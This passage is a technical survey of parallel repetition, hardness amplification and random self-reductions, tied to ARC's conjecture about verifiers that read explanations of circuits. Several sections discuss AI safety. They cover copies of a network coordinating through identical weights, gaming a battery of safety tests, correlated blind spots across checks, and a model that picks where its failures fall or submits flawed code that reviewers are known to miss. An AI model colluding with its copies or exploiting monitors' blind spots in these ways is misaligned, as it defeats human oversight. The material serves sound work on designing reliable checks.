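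Here g is the probability of losing a single game under the best strategy, ℓ is the combined length of the two answers in bits, and c is a constant. Suppose the players can win one game 99% of the time and their answers total nine bits. Then g³/(1 + ℓ) is one in ten million. If the games were independent, the exponent would be about −n/100. Ignoring c, the theorem therefore requires n to be 100,000 times as large as it would be for independent games to guarantee the same error.

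An exponential bound also holds for players who share entangled quantum particles. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof of this for all two-player games. Song improved the bound's dependence on g from the thirteenth power to the third.

The proof of the direct product theorem lets a single solver make up companion instances for the one it wants to solve. Two isolated players can't easily do this, since each would have to invent companion questions that match the other's. The isolation also protects the verifier, because players who could exchange all their questions could win every copy of many games. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) determines how much they can communicate before the exponential decay disappears.

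Agreeing on a strategy beforehand is always allowed. Two copies of the same network that check each other's answers could coordinate this way without exchanging messages, because their identical weights can already contain the strategy.

### Three or more provers

For three or more provers, the general question was still open in October 2026. Braverman and Minzer (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*, report that the best result for all games shows only that the chance of winning all n copies tends to zero as n grows. The known bound on that chance is one over the inverse Ackermann function of n, which is useless in practice because the function stays in single digits for any number of games that anyone could play.

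A standard test case is the GHZ game. The referee sends one bit to each of three players, always with an even number of 1s. Each player answers with a bit, and they win if the sum of their answers is odd exactly when at least one of them received a 1. Any two players' questions determine the third, and such strong correlations are an obstacle for the methods that work with two players. *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (2025) explains that those methods give exponential decay for *connected* games, where the referee can get from any allowed set of questions to any other, through allowed sets, by changing one player's question at a time. The GHZ game is not connected, because changing a single bit makes the number of 1s odd.

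*Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness* (Liu, Lovett and Mittal, 2026) proves that for every three-player game with these questions and a value below 1, the chance of winning all n copies is at most exp(−n^c) for some constant c > 0. Earlier bounds shrank only polynomially in n. In October 2026, Braverman and Minzer proved fully exponential decay, for any number of players, in *XOR games*, where the verifier looks only at the sum of the answers. Their proof bounds the value of a single game with a chain of Cauchy–Schwarz inequalities, each of which still holds when applied to all n copies at once.

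A theorem for all games may be hard to prove. *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025) notes that a strong enough theorem for one class of multiplayer games would imply new lower bounds on what Turing machines can compute quickly, and such bounds are notoriously difficult to establish.

### Puzzles whose answers nobody can check

Arguments, unlike proofs, are sound only against polynomial-time provers. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed in 1997 that parallel repetition reduces the error of every three-message argument, but does not reduce the error of some four-message arguments at all. In *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles*, Canetti, Halevi and Steiner turn the counterexample into a puzzle.

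The puzzle uses *commitments*, which fix a bit without revealing it, like a locked box. The setter locks a random bit in a box and gives it to the solver. The solver must return n − 1 other boxes, none of them a copy of the first, so that the n boxes together contain an even number of 1s. We assume that nobody can use a box to make a new one with a related bit. The bits in the solver's boxes are then independent of the setter's bit, so the solver succeeds half of the time.

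Now the solver receives n such puzzles at once. It answers each puzzle with the other n − 1 puzzles, so each puzzle and its answer together make up the same n boxes. If these boxes contain an even number of 1s, all n answers are right, and otherwise all are wrong. The solver therefore solves all n puzzles with probability 1/2, the same as for one puzzle.

This left open whether enough copies of a fixed protocol would eventually reduce the error. Under common cryptographic assumptions, Pietrzak and Wikström constructed an eight-message argument whose error stays at the same constant for every polynomial number of parallel copies.

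The proof of the direct product theorem fails here because it requires discarding every run in which the solver gets a companion instance wrong. The solver's boxes stay locked, so even the person who set a puzzle can't tell whether an answer is right.

Canetti and colleagues prove that the success probabilities multiply if the puzzle's setter can check answers efficiently, using secret information from when the puzzle was made. They call such puzzles *weakly verifiable*. CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out programs, are an example. A program can't easily tell whether it has read the word correctly, but the website has the word stored. So if programs can read a CAPTCHA at most 10% of the time, a page with five of them lets a program through at most about once in 100,000 attempts.

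The bound by Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor was much weaker. For puzzles that programs solve 1% of the time, it guarantees an error of one in a million with about 1,800 copies, while the newer theorem guarantees the same error with three.

It also explains why three messages are safe. After the prover's first message, the verifier replies with a puzzle, and the prover's last message is an answer the verifier can check. With a fourth message, checking the answer may require further interaction.

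Haitner made parallel repetition work for arguments with any number of rounds by making each check *less* strict. In each of the m rounds, the verifier stops and accepts with probability 1/m. A cheating prover that could pass the original check half of the time may now pass up to 87.5% of the time, but repeating the modified check in parallel reduces that probability.

Berman and colleagues show how random stopping defeats the locked-box attack. In the four-message protocol, the verifier opens its box after receiving the prover's boxes, and the prover must then open its own. A cheating prover who passes the boxes of k verifiers around as its own can open them only after the verifiers do. With random stopping, about half of the verifiers stop in the first round. If any of the others stops in the second round, its box stays locked and the attack fails. For large k, the chance that none of them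 stops in that round is at most 2^(−k/4), or one in 33 million for k = 100.

Their paper also reduces the number of parallel copies needed. For an argument with ten rounds and an error of one half, Haitner's original analysis required about 550,000 copies to reduce the error to one in a million, ignoring constant factors. The new analysis requires about 280. They also prove that, in general, the number of copies has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

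ARC's conjectured verifier avoids the problem, because for 99% of random circuits there is no acceptable explanation to find.

### Pooled effort

The direct product theorem covers only solvers that are too small to solve even one instance reliably. Shaltiel disproved a stronger version, in which solving k instances takes about k times the resources of solving one, and a solver with less will almost certainly get some of them wrong.

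As a simplified example, suppose 1% of instances carry a visible mark. A marked instance takes a million steps to solve, and the others take one step. With fewer than a million steps, a solver can only guess "yes" or "no" on the marked instances, so it is wrong on 0.5% of all instances.

Among 1,000 random instances, about ten are marked. A solver that must use fewer than a million steps on each instance gets all 1,000 right with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A solver that can move steps from one instance to another gets them all right more than 99.8% of the time with about 20 million steps in total, which is enough for 20 marked instances. That averages about 20,000 steps per instance, a fiftieth of the million that a marked instance takes.

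*A strong direct sum theorem for distributional query complexity* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2024) gives the general trade-off for solvers measured by how many input bits they read. Suppose solving one instance with error δ requires reading d bits. For Shaltiel's function, reading about δkd bits in total is enough to solve all k instances almost perfectly. Drucker proved that for every function, a solver that reads a constant factor fewer than δkd bits is extremely unlikely to solve all k. So pooling reads across instances can reduce the total from kd to about δkd, but no further.

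Blanc and colleagues repair this by counting the average number of steps instead of the maximum. In the example, solving one instance perfectly takes up to a million steps but about 10,000 on average, because 99% of instances are easy. Solving 1,000 instances takes about ten million steps on average, 1,000 times as many. They prove that the average grows in proportion to the number of instances for every function, up to factors that depend on the permitted error. It remains open whether a similar change of measure would work for Boolean circuits, to which Shaltiel's counterexample also applies.

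The counterexample matters for interpreting test scores. If a model has to pass 1,000 safety tests and 990 of them are easy, its developer can spend the whole budget on the other ten instead of improving the model broadly.

Blanc and colleagues also point out that a guarantee about *most instances* may be impossible to strengthen without much more computation. Take a function whose answer is "no" if the first input bit is 0, and otherwise depends on whether the number of 1s among the remaining bits is odd. Always answering "no" is right on 75% of inputs without reading any bits. Being right on 87.5% requires reading every bit of at least a quarter of the inputs. By contrast, a randomised check that is right 75% of the time on every input could reach 87.5% with a few repetitions. ARC's 99% is also a share of instances, so a general-purpose method is unlikely to raise it, and an argument for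 raising it will have to use a property specific to reversible circuits.

### Combining claims when only a "yes" has an explanation

The parity in Yao's XOR lemma doesn't suit a verifier that reads explanations, because proving a parity requires proving the "no" answers as well as the "yes" answers. The verifier's rejection of an explanation doesn't prove a "no" answer, because the explanation may have been bad.

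For ARC's property P, a hit is a short proof that a circuit lacks P. A verifier for the claim "an odd number of these k circuits have P" could therefore accept explanations for an odd number of the circuits together with a hit for each of the others. But its error grows with k. Suppose all k circuits are random and lack P. If one of them is a false positive, a dishonest prover can supply its explanation and hits for the rest. With a 1% false-positive rate, the verifier may wrongly accept the claim about 2% of the time for two circuits and 63% of the time for a hundred. For the claim "all of these circuits have P", the corresponding figures are at most 0.01% and 10⁻²⁰⁰.

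O'Donnell's monotone functions avoid this because they need only proofs of "yes", but they amplify hardness less than parity does. Suppose each instance has a "yes" answer half of the time. "All k answers are yes" is a poor choice of function because it is almost never true, so a solver that always says "no" is almost always right. A majority vote comes out "yes" half of the time, but a few wrong answers usually don't change the result. A solver that is right on 99% of instances gets the majority of 1,001 answers right about 94% of the time, but gets their parity right barely more than half of the time.

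Other monotone functions do better than the majority, but they can't come close to parity. If a monotone function is true half of the time, at least one of the k answers decides the result on at least 1/k of inputs, and on those inputs the result matches that answer. That answer alone therefore predicts the result with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2k). For 1,000 instances, a solver that looks at only one of them is right about 50.05% of the time, compared with 50.00000008% for parity. With monotone functions, the advantage over guessing shrinks only polynomially with the number of instances, whereas the XOR lemma makes it shrink exponentially.

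### Ten checks with one blind spot

Suppose ten checks each miss 1% of unsafe networks. If their misses are independent, all ten miss a given unsafe network with probability 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. But suppose one unsafe network in a thousand has a kind of fault that none of the checks can detect. Then the combined miss rate is at least 10⁻³, however many more checks we add that also can't detect it.

The two cases look the same if we test only one check at a time:

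| Checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10007% |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% |

In the last column, each check misses all of the 0.1% in the blind spot and, independently, about 0.9% of the rest. Adding a second check gives nearly all the possible improvement.

Testing checks in pairs can reveal the difference. Among 10,000 networks known to be unsafe, two independent checks would both miss about one, while two checks with this blind spot would both miss about eleven. Rarer blind spots take more testing to find. To be 99% confident that ten checks together miss fewer than one unsafe network in a million, we would need to test them on about 4.6 million unsafe networks, and at least one check would have to catch each network. Nobody could measure a rate of 10⁻²⁰, so anyone who quotes such a figure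 is relying on an argument that the checks are independent.

Cryptographic protocols in which all parties use one shared random string can have the same weakness. Canetti and colleagues describe a cheating prover who always succeeds for a small fraction of these strings and always fails for the others. If that fraction is 1%, repeating the protocol with the same string leaves the error at 1%.

### A network that training has selected

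A direct product theorem needs many independent instances, but a company that wants a guarantee about its network has only one. Copies of the network have the same faults, and even separately trained networks may share some.

The 10⁻²⁰ for ten independent checks also assumes that the network is a random draw. It is the share of unsafe networks, drawn from some distribution, that pass all ten checks, and training that rewards passing the checks favors exactly those networks. A check that the developers never used in training or in choosing between networks keeps more of its value as evidence. It can still miss the same unsafe networks as the checks they did use, and it stops being independent as soon as they change the network in response to its result.

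The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes to prove that training methods such as debate produce models that answer correctly with probability 1 − ε. Learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as a random sample of the cases the model encounters, but the team warns that in the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced model could choose where they occur.

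Suppose a decision depends on 3¹² = 531,441 answers to the same yes-or-no question. A first layer of majority votes combines the answers in groups of three, a second layer combines those results in threes, and so on for twelve layers. If each answer is wrong independently with probability 1%, the final result is wrong with probability below 10^(−6,000). But if the errors are not independent, a model that is wrong on fewer than 1% of the answers could decide the outcome every time. Changing one vote takes only two of the three results below it, so changing the final result takes only 2¹² = 4,096 wrong answers in the right places, or 0.77% of the total.

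A single vote over all the answers would be much safer, because more than half of them would have to be wrong to change the result. The UK AISI team suggests averaging over many outputs as one simple way to limit the effect of any single output. This doesn't help when one output is enough to cause harm. For protocols that consult people, the team proposes assuming that the people are wrong on some unknown ε-fraction of questions. The protocol should then detect whether errors on some set of questions of that size could change the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. At ε = 1%, it would report uncertainty about the layered vote but not about the single vote.

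Open-ended tasks give a model even more room to choose. UK AISI expects the number of valid solutions to a coding or research task to grow exponentially with its length. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ programs that do what the user asked but contain a dangerous flaw, and ten independent reviewers each miss the flaw in 1% of them. Only one flawed program in 10²⁰ would get past all ten reviewers, but that is still more than ten billion programs. A model that picked a program at random would almost never choose one of these, but a model that knew which flaws the reviewers miss could submit one every time. Forcing the model to choose randomly among the valid solutions would take away this advantage, but UK AISI lists how to do this as an open problem.

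## From most circuits to all circuits

A guarantee that holds for 99% of circuits can fail for the particular circuit that training or an adversary has picked. For some problems, we can get around this with a technique from complexity theory called *random self-reduction*. We turn the instance we care about into several random instances, solve those, and compute the original answer from the results. This converts a solver that is right on most instances into one that is right on every instance, with high probability over the random choices made in the reduction.

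The coin tosses are essential. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out in their survey that a reduction gains nothing if it always makes the same queries on a given instance. A solver could give no answer to exactly those queries and still be right on almost all instances, so the reduction would have to work without the solver.

### The permanent of a matrix

The *permanent* of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products. Each product multiplies n entries, one from each row, with no two in the same column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for computing the permanent of large matrices. Such an algorithm could also be used to count the solutions of any problem in NP.

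Suppose a program computes permanents modulo a prime p, with p larger than n + 1, and is right for most matrices. We want the permanent of a particular matrix A, on which the program may be wrong. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, describe a method that works for any polynomial of low degree. For the permanent it goes like this:

1. Choose a matrix R whose entries are all random.
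2. Run the program on the n + 1 matrices A + R, A + 2R, and so on up to A + (n + 1)R.
3. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so its values at n + 1 points determine it. Find this polynomial.
4. Evaluate it at t = 0, where the matrix is A itself.

Take the 2 × 2 matrix above with p = 101, and suppose R has rows (5, 1) and (2, 7). The permanents at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 81, 24 and 41 modulo 101. Every polynomial G of degree 2 satisfies G(0) = 3G(1) − 3G(2) + G(3), so the permanent at t = 0 is 243 − 72 + 41 = 212, which is 10 modulo 101.

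Each matrix we ask about is uniformly random on its own, because adding a random matrix to A gives every possible matrix with the same probability. If the program is wrong on a fraction δ of matrices, the probability that at least one of the n + 1 answers is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities, (n + 1)δ. This bound holds even though the matrices all lie on one line through A and so are not independent. With δ = 1/(4(n + 1)), the result is right at least three quarters of the time, and a majority vote over fresh choices of R makes the error probability as small as we like.

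By this calculation, a 99% program is good enough for matrices up to 24 × 24. For larger ones, we can run the program on 2n points on the line instead of n + 1. If fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong, only one polynomial of degree n agrees with the rest, and standard decoding algorithms find it. A 99% program gets a quarter or more of the points wrong at most 4% of the time. Much weaker programs are also enough. Nareddy and Mishra (2024), in *Hardness Amplification via Group Theory*, cite a 1999 result by Cai and colleagues that computing the permanent correctly on a 1/poly(n) fraction of matrices is as hard as computing it on all of them.

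The method works because the permanent is a polynomial of low degree over a field with enough elements. Yes-or-no functions of n bits are not given in this form. Feigenbaum and Fortnow note that each one agrees on all n-bit inputs with some polynomial of degree at most n, and this polynomial has a random self-reduction. However, the self-reduction needs the polynomial's values at points along a line, some with coordinates such as 57, and a solver for the original question can answer only when every coordinate is 0 or 1.

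Another approach uses answers that we can check. In the discrete logarithm problem, we are given numbers g and y and must find an exponent x with gˣ = y modulo a prime. We can multiply y by g raised to a random power r, run the program on the product, and check its answer. If the answer is correct, we subtract r to get x. Every wrong answer fails the check, so a program that is right on only 1% of instances needs about a hundred tries.

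### A similar reduction for property P

A reversible circuit on 3n bits has ARC's property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. Copying the permanent's reduction directly can't work. Always answering "lacks P" is almost never wrong on random circuits, so if a reduction queried only random circuits, we could answer its queries this way and get an efficient randomised algorithm for P, and hence for every problem in NP.

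A verifier needs something different, namely a way to randomise circuits that keeps P intact when it is there. The following argument is a derivation from the definitions and not a published theorem. It makes these assumptions:

- ARC's 99% conjecture is true, and V is the verifier it describes.
- An efficient randomised procedure T turns any circuit C into another circuit T(C).
- If C has P, then T(C) always has P.
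- If C lacks P, then T(C) has almost the same distribution as a random circuit that lacks P. The probability of any set of circuits differs by at most a tiny amount ε.

We can now build a stronger verifier W. Given C, W runs T on C k times, using fresh random coins each time, and sends the k resulting circuits to a prover. The prover returns an explanation for each circuit, and W accepts if V accepts all of them.

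If C has P, so do all k new circuits, and V's completeness guarantees that each has an explanation V accepts. If C lacks P, each new circuit has such an explanation with probability at most about 0.01 + ε. Because the coins are independent, the probability that all k have one is at most about (0.01 + ε)ᵏ, which is about one in a million for k = 3. This bound holds for *every* circuit C that lacks P, including one an adversary chose to fool V.

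W's conversation consists of a random message from the verifier and a reply from the prover. Problems with proofs of this kind form the class AM. Deciding P is coNP-hard, so all of coNP would be in AM, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. We could also remove the randomness by Adleman's argument. At n = 100 there are about 2^(27.9 million) circuits, so with k a little above 4.2 million, the error on each circuit is small enough for one fixed list of coin tosses to work for all of them.

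T would cause the collapse even without V, so the collapse isn't an argument against V. A verifier could test the claim that C has P in the same way as the claim that two graphs are different. It would secretly choose either T(C) or a fresh random circuit, send it to the prover, and ask which it was. If C has P, so does T(C), while the random circuit almost certainly doesn't, so a prover with unlimited computing power can tell them apart. If C lacks P, even that prover can barely distinguish the two and is right only about half of the time. Twenty repetitions reduce the chance that the verifier is fooled to about one in a million. So if the hierarchy doesn't collapse, T doesn't exist, and the 99% conjecture is unaffected.

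We can build part of T, which shows where the difficulty is. Suppose a circuit C has exactly one hit. We add 3n wires that pass straight through and require n of them to be zero. The new circuit has 6n wires, of which 2n must be zero at both ends. The other 2n added wires can take any values, so the single hit becomes 2²ⁿ hits, exactly the average for a random circuit of the new size. If C has no hits, neither does the new circuit. If C has several, the new circuit has more than the average, and T would have to correct this. Next, we surround the new circuit with random circuits that never change whether a string ends in 2n zeros. These move the hits without changing their number.

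The result can look like a random shuffle from its inputs and outputs, but anyone who reads the gates will find C in the middle. T would have to rewrite the gates so thoroughly that the circuit's description became random too. The kind of obfuscation Canetti and colleagues propose is designed only to fool efficient observers. That is not enough here, because the scrambled circuits could still be a tiny share of all circuits. V is allowed false positives on any 1% of circuits, so it could wrongly accept all of the scrambled ones. The published argument for raising ARC's 99% relies on a different assumption, called Reduction-Regularity.

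Where a random self-reduction does exist for a hard enough problem, it rules out short explanations even for most instances. Suppose a perfectly sound verifier had short explanations for the permanents of 99% of random matrices. To certify the permanent of any n × n matrix A, it could pick 2n points on a random line through A and ask for an explained value at each. The permanent along the line is a polynomial of degree at most n, so the verifier would need only n + 1 of these values to find it. Since permanents can encode the number of hits in a circuit, coNP would again be in AM. So typical matrices probably have no short explanations for their permanents. ARC's conjecture doesn't require any, because a typical value isn't surprising.

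### Reductions that ask all their questions at once

Feigenbaum and Fortnow studied *non-adaptive* reductions, in which no question depends on the answers to earlier ones. The questions may be related, but the distribution of each one may depend only on the length of the instance. The permanent has such a reduction. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem also had one, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

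Their proof turns such a reduction into a way to prove "no" answers. Suppose the reduction makes k queries, and a prover wants to convince a verifier that x is a "no" instance.

1. The verifier runs the reduction 9k³ times with fresh coins and sends the prover all the questions.
2. The prover answers every question and attaches a short proof to each "yes".
3. The verifier checks the proofs, checks that every run of the reduction ends in "no", and checks that there are enough "yes" answers.

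The prover can't falsely answer "yes", because every "yes" needs a proof. It can lie only by answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes", and the count in step 3 reveals if it does this too often.

With k = 10 there are 9,000 runs. Suppose the correct answer to each of the ten questions is "yes" half the time. We then expect about 4,500 "yes" answers to each question, and the verifier tolerates a shortfall of 600. If x is really a "yes" instance, the prover has to lie at least once in almost every run, because with correct answers the reduction would almost always end in "yes". Spread over ten questions, these roughly 9,000 lies must hide about 900 "yes" answers to at least one of them. That usually leaves about 3,600, below the 3,900 the verifier requires. The prover would escape detection only if about 300 more "yes" instances than expected turned up by chance, which has a probability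 of at most about two in a billion for any one question.

The verifier needs the expected number of "yes" answers for each of the k questions. Each question's distribution depends only on the length of x, so the verifier can store these k numbers in advance for each length. Because it uses this stored advice, the theorem gives a collapse to the third level instead of the second.

The proof doesn't apply to the permanent, because a claimed value has no short proof that the verifier could ask for. Feigenbaum and Fortnow show that some very hard problems do have random self-reductions if later questions may depend on earlier answers. These include the complete problems for PP, a class that contains NP.

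Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, removed the condition on how the reduction distributes its questions. They consider any non-adaptive reduction that solves a problem on every instance, given any solver that is right on all but a 1/poly(n) fraction of the instances of some NP problem. These instances can come from any efficiently samplable distribution. If such a reduction exists for an NP-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy again collapses to the third level.

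The expected number of "yes" answers may now depend on x, so the verifier can't store it. Bogdanov and Trevisan have the verifier estimate it by hiding one of the reduction's questions among many random instances. The prover can lie about only a few of these instances without producing a suspicious number of "yes" answers, and it doesn't know which one is the reduction's question.

Hiding fails if the reduction generates some question far more often than a random draw would, because the prover could then recognise it. The verifier can instead answer "no" to all such questions. Suppose the reduction generates ten questions and works with any solver that is right on 99% of instances. Call an instance heavy if the reduction generates it more than 1,000 times as often as one uniform random draw would. With only ten questions, at most 1% of instances can be heavy. A solver that answers "no" on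 the heavy instances and correctly on the rest is therefore right on at least 99% of instances, so the reduction must succeed with that solver too. Most of the rest of the proof deals with checking the prover's claims about which instances are heavy.

These theorems are about solvers. T would not help a solver, because it gives us no way to improve on a program that always outputs "lacks P". The two settings still lead to similar collapses because in both, a verifier asks for explanations of random instances and uses the replies to settle a claim about a fixed instance.

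### Reductions that escape

An adaptive reduction, which uses earlier answers to choose later questions, falls outside both theorems. Some examples concern *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ajtai showed that any algorithm for finding short vectors in random lattices of a certain kind could be used to approximate the shortest vector in every lattice, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on this result. However, the approximation problem is in both NP and coNP, so it is unlikely to be NP-complete. Hirahara (2021) writes in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* that no known adaptive reduction gets past the limit Bogdanov and Trevisan proved for non-adaptive ones.

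Both theorems also assume that the reduction is *black-box*, meaning that it uses only the solver's answers and must work however slowly the solver produces them. *Non-black-box Worst-case to Average-case Reductions within NP* (Hirahara, 2019) avoids this limit by using the solver's speed. Its reduction is for the problem of finding the shortest program that prints a given string within a given number of steps. For example, a very short program can print a million zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves.

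Hirahara starts with an efficient algorithm that recognises compressible strings among random ones. It may answer "don't know", but it is never wrong. Hirahara uses it to build an efficient randomised algorithm that compresses *every* string almost as well as possible. If the shortest program for a string has length k, the new algorithm finds one that is longer by about √k, up to logarithmic factors, and that may take polynomially more steps to run.

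The reduction isn't black-box, because the program it finds contains the original algorithm as a subroutine. If that algorithm were slow, the program would be slow too and wouldn't count as a solution. A non-adaptive black-box reduction would place this compression problem in coNP if we allow stored advice, but there is good evidence that the problem is outside coNP. Nobody had shown the problem to be NP-complete. If it were, Hirahara's result would rule out *Heuristica*, Impagliazzo's name for a world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average.

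The 2021 paper extends the approach to whole classes of problems. Suppose every NP problem is easy on average under every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Then an algorithm can solve every instance of any NP problem whose "yes" instances each have exactly one valid proof, in time 2^(O(n/log n)). For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, the same time bound holds for every instance of those problems. The bound is larger than any polynomial because the proof composes the assumed algorithm with itself about log n times.

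In October 2026 it was still open whether the bound could be made polynomial, even for the hierarchy as a whole. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, proved that this question is equivalent to one about compression. Consider two tasks, each of which involves distinguishing strings that have a short program running in t steps from strings that don't:

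- In the *standard gap* task, the second group has no program of nearly that length even with poly(t) steps. If t is a million, this might mean a trillion.
- In the *mild gap* task, the second group has no such program with t + poly(n) steps, which is only a fixed amount more than t for strings of a given length.

The programs may also look up answers to problems in the polynomial hierarchy. An efficient algorithm for the standard gap exists exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and one for the mild gap exists exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. So the open question is whether an efficient algorithm for the standard gap would always give us one for the mild gap.

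Goldberg and colleagues show that the gap in running time disappears if the algorithms only have to work on average. They also show that proving the same for the worst case will take special techniques. Most arguments in complexity theory remain valid if every program gets access to the same outside source of answers. But with some such source, the standard gap is easy and the mild gap is hard, so no argument of this kind can prove that the mild gap is easy whenever the standard gap is.

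None of this raises V's 99%. Hirahara's results assume that an entire class of problems is easy on average, and they depend on a fast algorithm that finds answers unaided. V only checks explanations, and finding them may be infeasible, so there is no fast algorithm to build into a program.

### Errors in random places

A more modest aim is to correct almost every pattern of errors. Nareddy and Mishra (2025), in *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory*, do this for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. They consider a table of answers for all formulas of a given size, in which just under half of the entries, chosen at random, are wrong. A deterministic polynomial-time procedure can use this table to find the right answer for every formula. It fails only for an exponentially small share of the possible sets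 of wrong entries. The paper proves the same for several other NP-complete problems, including finding cliques and Hamiltonian cycles in graphs.

Renaming the variables of a formula doesn't change whether it is satisfiable, so we can look up the answers for many renamed versions and take the majority. Some formulas are so symmetric that renaming produces few different versions, but these are simple enough to solve directly.

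The result is close to the best possible for non-adaptive methods. If such a method worked for every set of wrong entries, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, by a theorem of Bogdanov and Trevisan. If it worked even when exactly half of the entries were wrong, we could replace the table with coin tosses and solve NP problems efficiently.

Reversible circuits also have symmetries of this kind. Relabelling the first 2n wires among themselves, and the last n among themselves, never changes the number of hits. If V's false positives were a random 1% of circuits, a verifier could demand explanations for k relabelled copies and reduce the error to about 0.01ᵏ for any circuit without too much symmetry. But V's false positives are likely to share structure that relabelling preserves. Neyman's example is a circuit that leaves n of its first 2n wires unchanged, which remains true after relabelling.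 Nareddy and Mishra's theorem also concerns a table of answers without explanations, so it doesn't cover V even where V's errors are scattered.

### From average to best case, with explanations

*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2026; first released in November 2025) studies verifiers that receive explanations. It starts with a generator G that stretches n bits into more than 10n bits. G can output only a tiny fraction of the strings of that length, so the claim "G never outputs z" is true for nearly every such string z. But the claim covers all 2ⁿ inputs, so it may have no short proof.

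The paper assumes that G is a *demi-bits generator*, meaning that any efficient verifier that accepts a noticeable share of all long strings, given suitable explanations, also accepts some output of G. This makes it hard to prove that an average string z is not an output of G. From G, the paper constructs new generators for which the corresponding claim is hard to prove for *every* string, even the easiest one. It calls this an average-case to best-case reduction.

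The construction applies a hash function h to G's output, shortening it to m bits, where m is still larger than n. The proof that some h works is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that for every h there is at least one string y with a short proof that h(G(x)) is never equal to y.
2. Build a verifier for claims about G. To show that G never outputs z, the prover names an h, together with a short proof that h(G(x)) never equals h(z).
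3. If z is an output of G, then h(z) is an output of the combined generator for every h, so no such proof exists. The new verifier never accepts an output of G.
4. If z is random, h(z) behaves like a random string as h varies. There are so many choices of h that, for nearly every z, at least one of them sends z to a string with a short proof.

The new verifier therefore accepts nearly all strings and no outputs of G, which contradicts the assumption about G.

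Read forwards, these steps amplify a verifier that can certify just one string for each h into one that certifies nearly all strings for G. But the steps amplify a different guarantee from ARC's. The verifiers here are perfectly sound, and amplification increases the share of true claims that have explanations. V already has explanations for every circuit with P, and the problem is that it sometimes accepts circuits without P.

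The theorem doesn't contradict ARC's conjecture either, although it implies that many true claims have no short explanation. The claim "G never outputs z" is true for almost every z, so its truth for a particular z is not a coincidence and doesn't need an explanation.

The difference in soundness also determines who may choose the transformation. Ren and colleagues can let the prover pick h after seeing z, because no choice of h makes their verifier accept a false claim. V can accept false claims, so a prover who could choose how T transforms a circuit would look for a choice that makes V accept one. W must therefore make the choice itself, at random.

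## A conditional proof that 99% can be raised

In March 2025, a month after ARC published its 99% conjecture, a LessWrong user called glauberdebona posted *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*. The post proves that, under one extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which any fixed percentage below 100% can replace the 99%. The proof turns the question of whether a circuit fools the verifier into a question about a second circuit, then applies the same verifier to that circuit. It needs neither fresh coins nor companion circuits.

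### Checking the circuit twice

Let V₀ be the verifier from the conjecture, and let V₀′ be the set of its false positives. These are the reversible circuits that have a hit, and so lack property P, but have an explanation that V₀ accepts.

Anyone who wants to prove that a circuit C is in V₀′ can show the hit and the explanation. V₀′ is therefore an NP problem. Deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete, so every NP problem translates into it. This gives us a *reduction* f₀, a polynomial-time algorithm that turns any circuit C into another reversible circuit f₀(C) such that

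C is in V₀′ exactly when f₀(C) lacks P.

We can build one such f₀ with the construction ARC used to show that deciding P is coNP-hard. We start with a Boolean circuit D whose input u consists of a possible explanation and a possible hit. D outputs 1 if V₀ accepts C with that explanation and the hit is genuine. The construction turns D into a reversible circuit f₀(C) on three strings u, y and z. This circuit changes only z, and it has a hit exactly when some u makes D output 1, which happens exactly when C is a false positive. f₀(C) is much larger than C. At n = 100, if explanations are as long as the description of a random circuit (27.9 million bits), f₀(C) has about 84 million wires, while C has 300.

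The new verifier V₁ takes two explanations, π and π′. It accepts C if V₀ accepts both C with π and f₀(C) with π′.

V₁ is still complete. If C has P, then V₀ accepts C with some π. C is not a false positive, so f₀(C) has P as well, and V₀ accepts f₀(C) with some π′.

Now suppose that C lacks P. If V₀ has no acceptable explanation for C, V₁ rejects it too. If C is a false positive of V₀, then f₀(C) lacks P, and there are two possibilities:

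- V₀ has no acceptable explanation for f₀(C). V₁ then rejects C, and we have removed a false positive.
- V₀ has an acceptable explanation for f₀(C), so f₀(C) is a false positive too. V₁ then accepts C, just as V₀ did.

π′ is in effect an argument that C is not one of V₀'s mistakes. V₀ checks π′ the same way it checks any other argument, so it may be wrong about π′ too. If NP ≠ coNP, V₀ must sometimes be wrong about such arguments, because otherwise V₁ would have no false positives.

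### Reduction-Regularity

Nothing so far guarantees that V₁ is better than V₀. The conjecture limits V₀'s errors on random circuits, but f₀(C) is not a random circuit, and V₀ could be wrong about every circuit that f₀ produces from a false positive. The post rules this out with an assumption called *Reduction-Regularity*.

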